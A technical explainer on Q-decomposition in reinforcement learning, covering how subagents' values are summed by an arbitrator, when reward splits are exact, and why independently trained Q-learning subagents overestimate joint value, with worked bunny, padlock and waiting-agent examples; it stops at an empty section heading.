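# Splitting a Reward Among Subagents Whose Values a Central Arbitrator Adds Up

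## The design and the reinforcement learning behind it

Q-decomposition is a method for building one reinforcement learning agent out of several simpler learners, called subagents. Each subagent receives one part of the agent's reward and estimates how much of that part each available action will earn over time. A central arbitrator adds up the estimates for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Russell and Zimdars (2003) named the method and presented its two best-known results in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

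A bunny makes a convenient example. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, put one on a grid with a piece of food and a wolf, and let it move one square north, south, east or west at each step. When the bunny eats, new food appears elsewhere. When the wolf catches it, the bunny reappears in another place and the game carries on. The agent has two subagents, FindFood and AvoidWolf, one for each goal. Suppose the food lies to the north, the wolf is close to it, and a longer path to the food leads off to the east. After some training the subagents might output these numbers (an invented case):

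| Action | FindFood | AvoidWolf | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| East | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| South | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| West | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

FindFood alone would send the bunny north, and AvoidWolf alone would send it south. The arbitrator only adds up their values for each direction and picks the largest sum, which is 1.1 for east. It is harder to decide what the values should measure and how a subagent can learn them when the arbitrator chooses where the bunny goes.

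### States, rewards and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its behaviour by acting in an environment and receiving rewards. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) gives the standard definition. A *state* $s$ describes the whole situation at one moment, which for the bunny means the squares occupied by the bunny, the food and the wolf. An *action* $a$ is one of the four moves. After each action, the environment passes to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the bunny reached its square.

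Simpkins and Isbell give FindFood a reward of 1.0 for eating and −0.1 for every step without food. AvoidWolf gets −1.0 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every step without meeting it. An agent that adds its subagents' values tries to maximize the total reward, which is the sum of these component rewards.

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "walk towards the food unless the wolf is within two squares". To compare policies one needs a way to weigh rewards now against rewards later, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, supplies it: a reward $n$ steps away counts for $\gamma^n$ of its face value. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards from some moment on:

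$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Suppose a bunny walks two steps and eats on the third, with the wolf nowhere near, and $\gamma = 0.9$, as in Simpkins and Isbell's experiments. Over those three steps, FindFood's return is −0.1 − 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.62, and AvoidWolf's is 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.271. The total rewards at the three steps are 0, 0 and 1.1, which give a discounted return of 0.891, the sum of the two subagents' returns.

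The *Q-value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ after that. It is an expectation because the wolf's moves are uncertain. An action has a Q-value only relative to a policy for what follows. For example, FindFood's Q-value for "north" is high if the policy then takes the bunny on to the food, and low if the policy turns it back at the next square. Much of the trouble with Q-decomposition comes from this dependence on the policy.

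The *greedy action* in a state is the one with the highest Q-value. In the table, FindFood's greedy action is north, AvoidWolf's is south, and the joint-greedy action, the one with the highest sum, is east.

Q-values in one state constrain those in the next, and the Bellman equation expresses the link. For a fixed policy it reads

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))\,\right]$$

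where $r$ is the immediate reward and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the possible next states $s'$, each weighted by its probability $P(s'|s,a)$. The value of a move is thus the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next. An optimal policy earns the highest expected return from every state, and its Q-values, written $Q^*$, satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

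The only difference is in the last term, which uses the best next action instead of the policy's next action. As Dietterich notes, any policy that is greedy with respect to $Q^*$ is optimal, so an agent that knew $Q^*$ could act optimally by comparing four values at each step.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Solving these equations directly requires the probabilities $P$, which a learner usually lacks. It can work from experience instead. Q-learning and Sarsa are two rules for doing so. Both start from arbitrary values, and after each step both move the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new one:

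$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\right]$$

In the Sarsa update, $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes in the new state. (The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action.) Q-learning instead uses the highest value of any action in the new state, regardless of which action the agent takes next. It is therefore a sampled version of the Bellman equation for the optimal policy, and Humphrys (1996), in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*, restates the standard result that its values converge to $Q^*$ under certain conditions. Sarsa is a sampled version of the fixed-policy equation and estimates the value of the behaviour the agent is following. Researchers therefore call Q-learning "off-policy"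 and Sarsa "on-policy".

For an agent with a single learner, the choice often matters little. Such an agent typically takes its greedy action, the one with the highest value, on most steps and explores with a random action on the rest. The two updates are the same whenever the next action is greedy.

The action a subagent values most may not be the one taken next, because the arbitrator picks actions from the summed values. Suppose FindFood values going north from some square at 0.6. The bunny goes north and finds nothing, for a reward of −0.1. In the new square FindFood's highest value is 0.9, for another step north, but the wolf is near and the arbitrator sends the bunny east, which FindFood values at 0.5. Take $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Q-learning uses the value of the second step north, even though the bunny doesn't take it, so the target is −0.1 + 0.81 = 0.71 and the estimate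 rises to 0.611. Sarsa uses the value of the step east, so the target is −0.1 + 0.45 = 0.35 and the estimate falls to 0.575.

### Q-decomposition and GM-Sarsa

Russell and Zimdars describe what they call "a very simple agent design method". Each subagent has its own reward function and runs its own reinforcement learning process. At every step it supplies the arbitrator with a Q-value for each possible action, computed from its own reward, and the arbitrator selects an action that maximises the sum:

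$$a = \arg\max_{a} \sum_i Q_i(s,a)$$

Russell and Zimdars showed that if every subagent learns by Sarsa, the agent achieves a globally optimal policy, meaning one that is optimal for the total reward. They also showed that local Q-learning leads to globally suboptimal behaviour. Roughly, Sarsa subagents all evaluate the policy the agent follows, so their values add up to that policy's value, while Q-learning subagents each evaluate a different policy that the agent does not follow. Russell and Zimdars illustrated the results in two domains, which *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) identifies as racing and scheduling.

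The usual reason for splitting the learner, instead of training a single one on the sum of the component rewards, is that the subagents need smaller tables. On a 5×5 grid, the bunny, wolf and food can be arranged in 25³ = 15,625 ways, so a single learner with four actions needs a table of 62,500 Q-values. FindFood can ignore the wolf and AvoidWolf can ignore the food, so each needs only 25² = 625 states, and their two tables together hold 5,000 values. Russell and Zimdars claim this kind of saving only "in some cases", and *Provably Efficient Reward Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2025) restates their argument the same way: learning is faster because each value function depends on only some of the input features.

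Laroche and colleagues say, however, that Russell and Zimdars's theory does not cover subagents that train on a reduced state. If they are right, a designer who uses reduced states to keep the subagents' tables small cannot assume that the guarantee of a global optimum still holds.

Besides making large problems more manageable, splitting can help an agent balance competing needs. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) gave an agent the task of keeping several internal variables in balance, much as an animal regulates its needs. They compared one deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning, with a modular network that had a separate Q-learner for each variable. The modular agent needed very little externally imposed exploration, learned from less experience and performed better under disturbances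 unlike its training conditions. Under Russell and Zimdars's second result, a design whose modules are Q-learners has no guarantee of optimality, but this comparison shows that it can still beat the single learner it replaces.

Sprague and Ballard (2003), in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)*, published an equivalent method in the same year under the name GM-Sarsa, where GM stands for "greatest mass", the largest summed value. They start from several Markov decision processes, one per goal, that must share actions. Earlier methods found the best policy for each goal separately and then merged the policies, which Sprague and Ballard object may or may not work well. In GM-Sarsa, each component learns in the context of the whole task. They claim less than Russell and Zimdars, speaking only of "approximate solutions" to such problems. The difference is probably due to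 what each component observes. Laroche and colleagues say that Sprague and Ballard did not address the fact that a component with only part of the state cannot accurately estimate the agent's policy, which puts convergence at risk.

Later papers use both names, and also call subagents "modules" or "advisors" and the arbitrator an "aggregator". Simpkins and Isbell list applications of GM-Sarsa to eye-movement scheduling, adaptive robot control, maintenance planning in the petroleum industry and interactive storytelling. In recent work, designers can still choose the update rule. *Strategy Masking* (2025) multiplies each component's values by an adjustable weight so that a designer can alter behaviour after training. It gives versions for Sarsa, Q-learning and "expected Sarsa", which averages over the next actions the policy might take.

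Hierarchical reinforcement learning, such as Dietterich's MAXQ method, splits a task over time into subtasks that call one another like subroutines, whereas the subagents in Q-decomposition all run at every step. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) covers multi-agent value decomposition, in which several bodies each choose their own action and share one team reward, which a network learns to divide among them. Q-decomposition has one body that takes one action per step, and each subagent has its own reward from the start.

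### Why subagents report values and not recommendations

A subagent could instead send the arbitrator only the name of its best action. Russell and Zimdars say their approach has advantages over such designs, and the table of bunny values shows the main one. FindFood would recommend north and AvoidWolf south. East is second for both, only 0.2 below the top value each time, and has the highest sum. But no subagent recommends it, so an arbitrator that receives only recommendations has no way to find it.

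Humphrys had made the underlying point some years earlier. A reinforcement learner learns how much each action is worth as well as which one to take. An agent with one learner uses these values only to pick an action, but an agent with several goals can also use them to tell which goals can give way with little loss in a given state. Humphrys's own method, W-learning, makes partial use of them. Each subagent proposes its best action with a weight that reflects how much it stands to lose if another's action is taken, and the highest weight wins. In the bunny's case, AvoidWolf would lose 1.3 if the bunny went north (0.7 against −0.6) and FindFood would lose 0.7 if it went south (0.8 against 0.1). AvoidWolf therefore wins and the bunny goes south, for a joint value of 0.8. That is better than the 0.2 for north but worse than the 1.1 for east. Simpkins and Isbell concede that a method of their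 own, in which the arbitrator learns which module to obey, has the same weakness, because the best action may be one that no module would choose.

Collecting a score for every action had a precedent in robotics. *DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997) describes a navigation system in which separate behaviours vote on each of the robot's possible actions and an arbiter selects the action that best satisfies the system's prioritised goals. Rosenblatt stresses that the arbiter does not need to average commands. If one behaviour steers left round a tree and another steers right, averaging their commands would send the robot into the tree.

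Compromise actions may gain little in practice. In this literature, a *compromise* action is one that is best for no single goal but good for several together, such as a predator heading between two prey in case one of them bolts. *Compromise strategies for action selection* (2011) tested such behaviour experimentally and concluded that even optimal compromise had "a surprisingly small benefit" over behaviour without it. The chapter suggests that compromise helps more with high-level actions, such as "forage for food", than with low-level ones, such as moving a leg. One step on a grid is about as low-level as an action gets, so the bunny example may be better as an illustration of compromise than as evidence for its value.

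Besides allowing compromise, reporting values lets the arbitrator weigh how much the choice of action matters to each subagent. When the wolf is far away, AvoidWolf's four values hardly differ, so the differences among FindFood's values determine which action has the highest total. As the wolf approaches, the gap between AvoidWolf's best and worst actions widens until it outweighs any difference among FindFood's values. The bunny's priorities shift with the danger without anyone having to write a rule for when to stop eating and run. In both situations the winning action may well be one subagent's first choice, but the arbitrator could not tell whose to take from a list of first choices alone.

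## Splitting the reward so that the parts add up

Engineers often write a reward as several terms. In control tasks, these are usually task progress, control cost and smoothness, according to *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and some function combines them into a single number. Q-decomposition needs that function to be a sum, because the arbitrator only adds. If it is a sum and a few other conditions hold, the subagents' values for an action add up exactly to its joint value, which is its Q-value for the total reward.

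### Conditions for an exact split

On every transition, the component rewards must add up to the total reward:

$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_i R_i(s,a,s') \quad \text{for all } s, a, s'$$

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) states the condition in this form, and *Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators* (2023) credits the same assumption to Russell and Zimdars. The rewards must add up at every step, not just over a whole episode. Suppose FindFood receives its 1.0 for a meal one step late. The undiscounted totals still agree, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ the meal adds only 0.9 to the value of the move that reaches the food, instead of 1.0.

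The component returns must also come from the same sequence of actions. In Simpkins and Isbell's bunny world, every module observes the action the bunny took, the change of state that followed and its own reward, regardless of which module preferred that action.

Finally, all subagents need the same discount factor, and episodes must end for all of them at once. The second requirement follows from the first if the discount can depend on the state and action, because the end of an episode is then a transition with a discount of zero. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) uses such a discount to cover both tasks that end and tasks that go on forever.

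A programmer can easily end a subagent's task at the wrong point. The bunny's game continues after the wolf catches it, but a programmer might treat capture as the end for AvoidWolf and let FindFood continue. AvoidWolf would then value a capture at −1. In the real game, the bunny reappears and goes on earning 0.1 for each step without the wolf. If it never meets the wolf again, those later rewards are worth 0.9 at the moment of capture, so the correct value is −0.1. The joint value would be too low by 0.9, nearly as much as a meal is worth.

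A subagent may stop early if it can get no more reward. Van Seijen and colleagues use this in a task where the agent collects fruit. Once the agent has eaten a fruit, the value for that fruit is zero, and its subagent has nothing left to learn.

### Why the values add under one policy

Take any fixed policy $\pi$, and write $r_t$ for the total reward at step $t$ and $r_{i,t}$ for the part that goes to subagent $i$. Then

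$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^\pi(s,a) &= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i r_{i,t}\Big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_i \sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}\Big] \\
&= \sum_i \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}\Big] \\
&= \sum_i Q_i^\pi(s,a)
\end{aligned}
$$

where every expectation starts from state $s$ and action $a$. The first line is the definition of a Q-value. The second replaces the total reward by its parts, which the condition on transitions allows. The third adds the same numbers in a different order, subagent by subagent instead of step by step, and relies on all subagents having the same $\gamma$. The fourth uses the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This is true even when the parts depend on one another, as they do when a detour round the wolf delays a meal. The last line is the definition of a component Q-value.

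*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) proves the result by these steps, with a weight on each component. Van Seijen and colleagues give the same argument for a policy that picks actions at random, so the policy doesn't have to be a good one.

The policy must be the same for every component. The fourth line splits one average over possible futures into several, each still taken over the futures that $\pi$ produces. Suppose instead that FindFood's values are for a policy of heading straight for the food, while AvoidWolf's are for a policy of running from the wolf. Each set of values may be accurate for its own policy, but their sum is generally not the value of anything the bunny can do, since it can't follow both policies. Q-learning subagents have this problem, and their summed values are too high wherever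 their preferred policies conflict.

In MacGlashan and colleagues' version, the weights stay outside the component values, so a designer can double the weight on AvoidWolf and immediately compute what the current policy is worth under the new reward. They point out that this doesn't show how well the bunny would do after learning a new policy for that reward.

### Different discount factors

A designer might have good reasons to discount some rewards more steeply than others. Pitis gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5 from the play component, whose discount factor is 0.5. A day of work earns 0.3 from the work component, whose discount factor is 0.9. There is only one state, so today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's options. Adding the two components' returns gives these values:

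| Plan | Play | Work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table. An arbitrator that adds Q-values will always do this. Whatever policy the subagents are evaluating, future rewards are the same after either action, so the summed Q-value for play is always higher by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The arbitrator's rule goes wrong only because the discounts differ. With a common discount factor of 0.9, playing every day would be right, worth 5.00 against 3.00 for working.

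In terms of the Bellman equation, the summed values satisfy

$$\sum_i Q_i^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \sum_i \gamma_i\, Q_i^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\Big]$$

and there is no common $\gamma$ to take outside the last sum. Nor can one choose a suitable average. For the policy of always working, a single equation would read $3 = 0.3 + 3\gamma$, which requires $\gamma = 0.9$. For always playing it would read $1 = 0.5 + \gamma$, which requires $\gamma = 0.5$.

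Pitis proves a general version. If the combined value is a weighted sum of the component values, and the agent must rank tomorrow's actions the same way today as it will tomorrow, then every component must have the same discount as the combined value. Pitis avoids this restriction by letting the weights change with history, multiplying each one by its component's discount at every step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.70, and another day of play followed by work is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working. This method adds one number per component to the state and requires choosing an overall discount, which Pitis leaves open as a question of values.

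Parts with different discounts can still add up to a value with a single discount if the designer builds them to do so. *Separating value functions across time-scales* (2019) learns the value at the shortest time-scale and then the difference between each time-scale and the next, so the sum is the value at the longest. Each difference needs its own Bellman-like equation, in which the values at shorter time-scales act as rewards. This method splits the value function but not the reward.

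In *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) require all channels, their word for components, to use the same learning rates as well as the same discount factor. If every channel learns at the same rate $\alpha$, the sum of the estimates moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the sum of the targets, as a single learner's estimate would, which is generally not the case when the rates differ.

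### Choosing where to split

Infinitely many splits meet these conditions, and some are useless on their own. Fatemi and Tavakoli note that every channel can receive the entire reward, with weights that sum to one. This split is useful in their method because they transform each channel's values differently, but without those transformations every subagent still has to solve the original problem.

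Van Seijen and colleagues advise choosing the parts so that each depends mainly on a few state variables. In the bunny world, this replaces 15,625 states with two modules of 625 each, and the reduction grows with every new object. A second wolf would multiply the number of states in the undivided problem by 25, to 390,625, but the split agent would need only one more module of 625, with some loss of accuracy.

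Following this advice usually means splitting the reward by object. In the maze game that Laroche and colleagues use, the player collects fruit from up to 75 places while two ghosts wander, which makes roughly $10^{28}$ states. They assign one subagent to each possible fruit. Each subagent observes only the player's position (one of 76) and whether its fruit is still there, so it has 152 states. Van Seijen and colleagues do the same for the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, with a separate reward for each pellet, fruit and ghost. Their version of the full game has about $10^{77}$ states, but each value function they learn covers only about a thousand.

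*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) splits the reward by kind of event for a different purpose, to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. In its version of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft safely, the parts are the crash penalty, the landing bonus, two fuel costs and four smaller terms that guide the craft towards a good landing. MacGlashan and colleagues get nine parts from the same game by counting the left and right legs separately. The game's code already adds these terms together, so the researchers only had to expose them. Each subagent still needs almost the full state, because crashing and landing both depend on the craft's position, speed and angle. But an engineer can see whether the agent fired its engine to stay upright or to slow down.

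A third option is to split by the sign of the reward. Fatemi and Tavakoli put gains in one channel and the sizes of losses in another, and recover the reward by subtracting the second from the first. They do this because they want to learn the logarithm of the value, and negative numbers have no logarithm. They also describe a split by size for games like *Ms. Pac-Man*, where rewards range from 10 to 5,000. In an example with rewards up to 100, a reward of 40 appears as 0.4 in a channel with weight 100. The channels then have similar scales, but the large weight magnifies any error in that channel's values.

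Splitting the bunny's reward by sign, into gains and losses, would be a poor choice. The total reward is 1.1 for a meal with no wolf, −1.1 for meeting the wolf without a meal, and 0 otherwise. Both channels depend on the food and the wolf, so each needs all 15,625 states, and together they need twice the memory of an undivided learner. If each channel also learns independently, the split is another case of subagents valuing different policies.

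Some recent methods choose the split automatically. *TalkToAgent* (2025) prompts a language model to rewrite the code of a reward function so that it returns a list of named components instead of one number. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) learns an additive split whose parts are meant to be non-trivial and independently collectable by the agent. A short program can test any proposed split by adding up the components on recorded transitions and comparing the sum with the original reward.

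### A bonus for finishing two tasks

Some rewards have no useful split. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 at the end of the day if it has brought back both a padlock and its key, and nothing if it has only one of them. Giving one subagent 5 for the padlock and another 5 for the key does not reproduce this reward, because the parts add up to 5 when the robot brings back only one item.

Now suppose the robot has two plans to choose from. The first is certain to get the padlock but leaves the battery too low to reach the key. The second gets both items with probability 0.4 and neither otherwise. Under the true reward, ignoring discounting, the first plan is worth 0 and the second 4. Under the divided reward, the first is worth 5 and the second is still worth 4, so the robot chooses the first and gets the padlock without the key. A better learning rule would not help, because 5 and 4 are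 the correct values for the reward the designer wrote.

Changing the amounts doesn't help either. Let $f$ be the padlock subagent's reward and $g$ the key subagent's, with 1 for an item the robot has and 0 for one it lacks. The true reward requires

$$f(0)+g(0)=0,\quad f(1)+g(0)=0,\quad f(0)+g(1)=0,\quad f(1)+g(1)=10$$

Adding the first and last equations gives $f(0)+f(1)+g(0)+g(1)=10$, but adding the middle two shows that the same sum is 0. So no pair of rewards works if each depends on only one item.

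One subagent therefore has to receive the whole bonus and see both tasks. The bonus is still a valid component because, as MacGlashan and colleagues note, only the combination of components has to be linear, and each component may be any function of the state. Other rewards, such as a penalty for bumping into walls, can still go to separate subagents. The number of states the bonus subagent needs depends on the tasks. If the padlock and key lie at fixed squares on a 5×5 grid, it needs the robot's position and two yes-or-no facts, which makes 100 states. With ten items instead of two, it would need 25,600.

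Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar mistake in earlier work on combining tasks. One task is to reach the left side of a map and the other is to reach the bottom. The designer wants the agent to satisfy both by going to the bottom-left corner, but averaging the two rewards also gives the agent reward for stopping elsewhere along the left side or the bottom. Combining values learned separately doesn't solve the problem, because each task's values reflect only its nearest goal and may contain no information about the corner. Their method learns a value for every possible goal under each task, then takes the smaller of the two tasks' values instead of the sum. They prove that this is optimal when the environment is deterministic and the tasks differ only in their rewards at end states. An agent that keeps the adding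 arbitrator can't use this method, because it has to sum the values.

Many rewards fall somewhere between the bunny's and the padlock's. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the first blue ghost the player eats is worth 200 points, the second 400, the third 800 and the fourth 1,600, so a ghost's value depends on how many the player has already eaten. Van Seijen and colleagues gave every blue ghost a fixed weight of 1,000, so two ghosts counted for 2,000 when the game awards 600. The split by object could have been exact if each ghost's subagent had also observed how many ghosts the player had already eaten. With this small addition, a number from 0 to 3, the subagent's reward could match the game's on every transition.

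## Why subagents that learn independently misjudge joint value

Q-learning subagents misjudge joint value because each one learns as if it will make all the later decisions itself. Russell and Zimdars called this mistake the *illusion of control*.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) has a clear case of it. The agent weighs two moral theories, each with its own Q-values. It can save the people on a trolley track by pushing a large man, but it has to lie to a guard first. Utilitarianism, which here counts only the people harmed, is indifferent to the lie and may favour the push. Deontology, which judges the acts themselves, counts the lie as bad and the push as much worse. Lying and then not pushing is therefore a pointless outcome under both theories. Some invented rewards show how an agent can end up there anyway:

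| Subagent | Lie | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 3 |
| Deontological | −1 | −4 |

Doing nothing is worth 0, and there is no discounting. Before the lie, the utilitarian subagent values lying at 3, because its own best next action is to push. The deontological subagent values lying at −1, because its own best next action is to stop there. The sum is 2, so the agent lies. At the next step, the values sum to −1 for pushing and 0 for stopping, so the agent stops. In total it earns −1, which is worse than doing nothing.

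The agent lied without pushing in many of the situations the researchers tried when they trained each theory's values by Q-learning. This outcome almost disappeared when each theory learned from the agent's actual next action instead, and the researchers attribute the rare remaining cases to unstable training. Their arbitrator rescales the values before adding them, but the same problem occurs in the invented case, which has no rescaling.

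Not every Q-learning method has this problem. *Strategy Masking* updates every component using the next action with the highest weighted sum of the components' values, so no component learns as if it alone chose the actions.

### Why the summed values are never too low

For any set of Q-values,

$$\sum_i \max_a Q_i(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_i Q_i(s,a)$$

On the left, each subagent picks its own best action, while on the right they all share one. In the bunny's table from the first section, FindFood's highest value is 0.8, for north, and AvoidWolf's is 0.7, for south. These add up to 1.5, but the best single action, east, has a sum of only 1.1. Independent subagents use 0.8 and 0.7 to update the value of the move that brought the bunny to this square, as if it could then go north and south at once. With a discount of 0.9, they credit that move with a total of 1.35 in future value, although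 the best single action would give only 0.99.

The same inequality holds for the values the subagents settle on. Let $Q_i^*$ be the value subagent $i$ learns in the end, which is what it would earn if it chose every later action, and let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy for the total reward. No policy can earn a subagent more than its own best policy does, so $Q_i^*(s,a) \ge Q_i^{\pi^*}(s,a)$. Adding over the subagents gives

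$$\sum_i Q_i^*(s,a) \;\ge\; \sum_i Q_i^{\pi^*}(s,a) \;=\; Q^*(s,a)$$

where the equality holds because component values add up under a single policy. The summed values therefore never fall below the true optimum. The subagents' errors can't cancel out either, because each subagent's value is at least as high as what $\pi^*$ would earn it.

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, prove the bound differently, by showing that it still holds after each application of the Bellman equation. Their version allows any non-negative weights on the components. That restriction matters when the reward is split by sign, because the arbitrator then subtracts the values of the subagent for losses. If that subagent learned independently, it would estimate the largest losses it could incur, and the total could be too low.

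An upper bound can be useful in itself. In *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes*, Singh and Cohn start from the optimal solutions to several separate tasks and look for the best way to do them all together. They bound the joint value above by the sum of the separate optimal values and below by the largest of them, since the agent could do that task alone and, if no reward is negative, lose nothing on the others. Their algorithm tightens both bounds by updating them on the joint problem and discards any action whose upper bound falls below another action's lower bound.

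They tested it on a task much like the bunny's, with a predator, a piece of food and the same 15,625 joint states. The method found the optimal policy, and solving the joint problem from scratch took four to five times as many updates. An agent that acted greedily on the separate solutions performed well below the optimum. *Weakly Coupled Deep Q-Networks* (2023) also combines subagents' values into upper bounds, which guide Q-learning on the full problem. In both methods the separate values only bound the estimates, and the agent still has to learn about the joint problem.

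### A hidden bonus for disagreement

The size of the overestimate depends on how much the subagents disagree. Write $Q_\Sigma$ for the sum of the independently learned values, and $D(s)$ for the gap between the two sides of the first inequality in state $s$. In the bunny's table, $D$ is 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4. Adding up the subagents' Bellman equations gives

$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma D(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\Sigma(s',a')\,\right]$$

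This is the Bellman equation for an optimal policy, except for the extra reward $\gamma D(s')$. So an agent that acts on these sums behaves optimally for a different problem, one that adds a reward for entering states where its subagents disagree. The bunny would get an imaginary reward of 0.36 each time it moved into the state in the table.

The sum of the subagents' Q-values is exact when an optimal policy for the total reward is also optimal for every subagent from the next state on. Subagents can disagree about the current action without making the sum wrong, because a Q-value takes the first action as given. At the last decision of an episode, for example, the sums are correct however strongly the subagents disagree. Singh and Cohn point out that the sum would also be exact if every task could have its own action, with no constraints between them, because the agent could then do what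 is best for each. The bunny has one body, so its subagents avoid conflict only when they want the same move or when all but one are indifferent.

An inexact sum can still lead to the right choice. The arbitrator only compares actions, so overestimating them all by the same amount doesn't change which one it picks. The agent makes mistakes when some actions lead to more disagreement among the subagents than others.

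In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) bound the overestimate for learners that also earn a reward for acting randomly, and so spread their choices over all the good actions instead of committing to one. They average the Q-values of two separately trained learners and prove that the result exceeds the optimum by at most an amount that depends on how far the two policies diverge. The divergence acts as the reward in a separate Bellman equation, much as $D$ does above. For ordinary deterministic policies, the divergence is infinite unless the two are identical, so the bound is not useful for them.

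In one experiment, a robot arm had learned separately to stack Lego blocks and to avoid an obstacle. Using the stacking policy alone, it hit the obstacle every time and stacked the blocks in three of ten attempts. With the two sets of values combined, it avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten.

Combining values also worked in simulation for a learner without the randomness reward. One learner was trained on a cylinder's horizontal position and another on its vertical position, and their policies were combined to push the cylinder to a corner. The combined policies left it 0.09 to 0.19 units from the target on average, against 0.14 to 0.24 for policies trained on the corner directly. The two goals hardly conflict, since the horizontal goal can be met at any vertical position. Tasks like this may partly explain why *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement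 Learning* (2018) reports that splitting the reward works well in practice, while accepting that separate Q-learning isn't optimal.

### An agent that waits forever

When the goals do conflict, the agent can fail completely. Laroche and colleagues give a very small example, here with specific numbers. There is one state and there are three actions. Waiting earns nothing and leaves the agent where it is. Taking goal 1 earns 1 for subagent 1 and ends the episode. Taking goal 2 earns 0.8 for subagent 2 and also ends the episode. With a discount of 0.9, the subagents learn these values:

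| Action | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Sum | True optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.62 | 0.90 |
| Take goal 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Take goal 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Subagent 1 values waiting at 0.9 because it would take goal 1 at the next step. Subagent 2 values waiting at 0.72 because it would take goal 2. The agent can't do both, but the arbitrator adds the two values and chooses to wait. The agent is then in the same state with the same values, so it waits forever and earns nothing, although it could have earned 1 at the first step.

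The value of 1.62 consists entirely of imaginary bonuses. The separate maxima add up to 1.8 and the highest sum is 1.62, so $D$ is 0.18 and each wait adds a bonus of 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.162. If the bonus is added at every step forever, with a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 0.162 / 0.1 = 1.62.

More training wouldn't help, because each subagent's values are already correct for the policy it assumes. Laroche and colleagues restate a theorem by Van Seijen and colleagues that independent subagents converge if each one's state representation is Markov. Convergence of their values therefore doesn't show that the agent behaves well.

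Waiting wins whenever its sum is greater than the larger reward:

$$\gamma(1 + 0.8) > 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma > \frac{1}{1.8} \approx 0.56$$

For rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the threshold is the larger reward divided by $r_1 + r_2$. With two goals, the threshold is lowest when the rewards are equal, at 0.5. If goal 1 were worth 1 and goal 2 only 0.1, the threshold would be about 0.91, and an agent with a discount of 0.9 would correctly take goal 1. Extra goals make the problem worse, and with ten equal goals, each with its own subagent, the agent waits forever at any discount above 0.1.

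### Attractors

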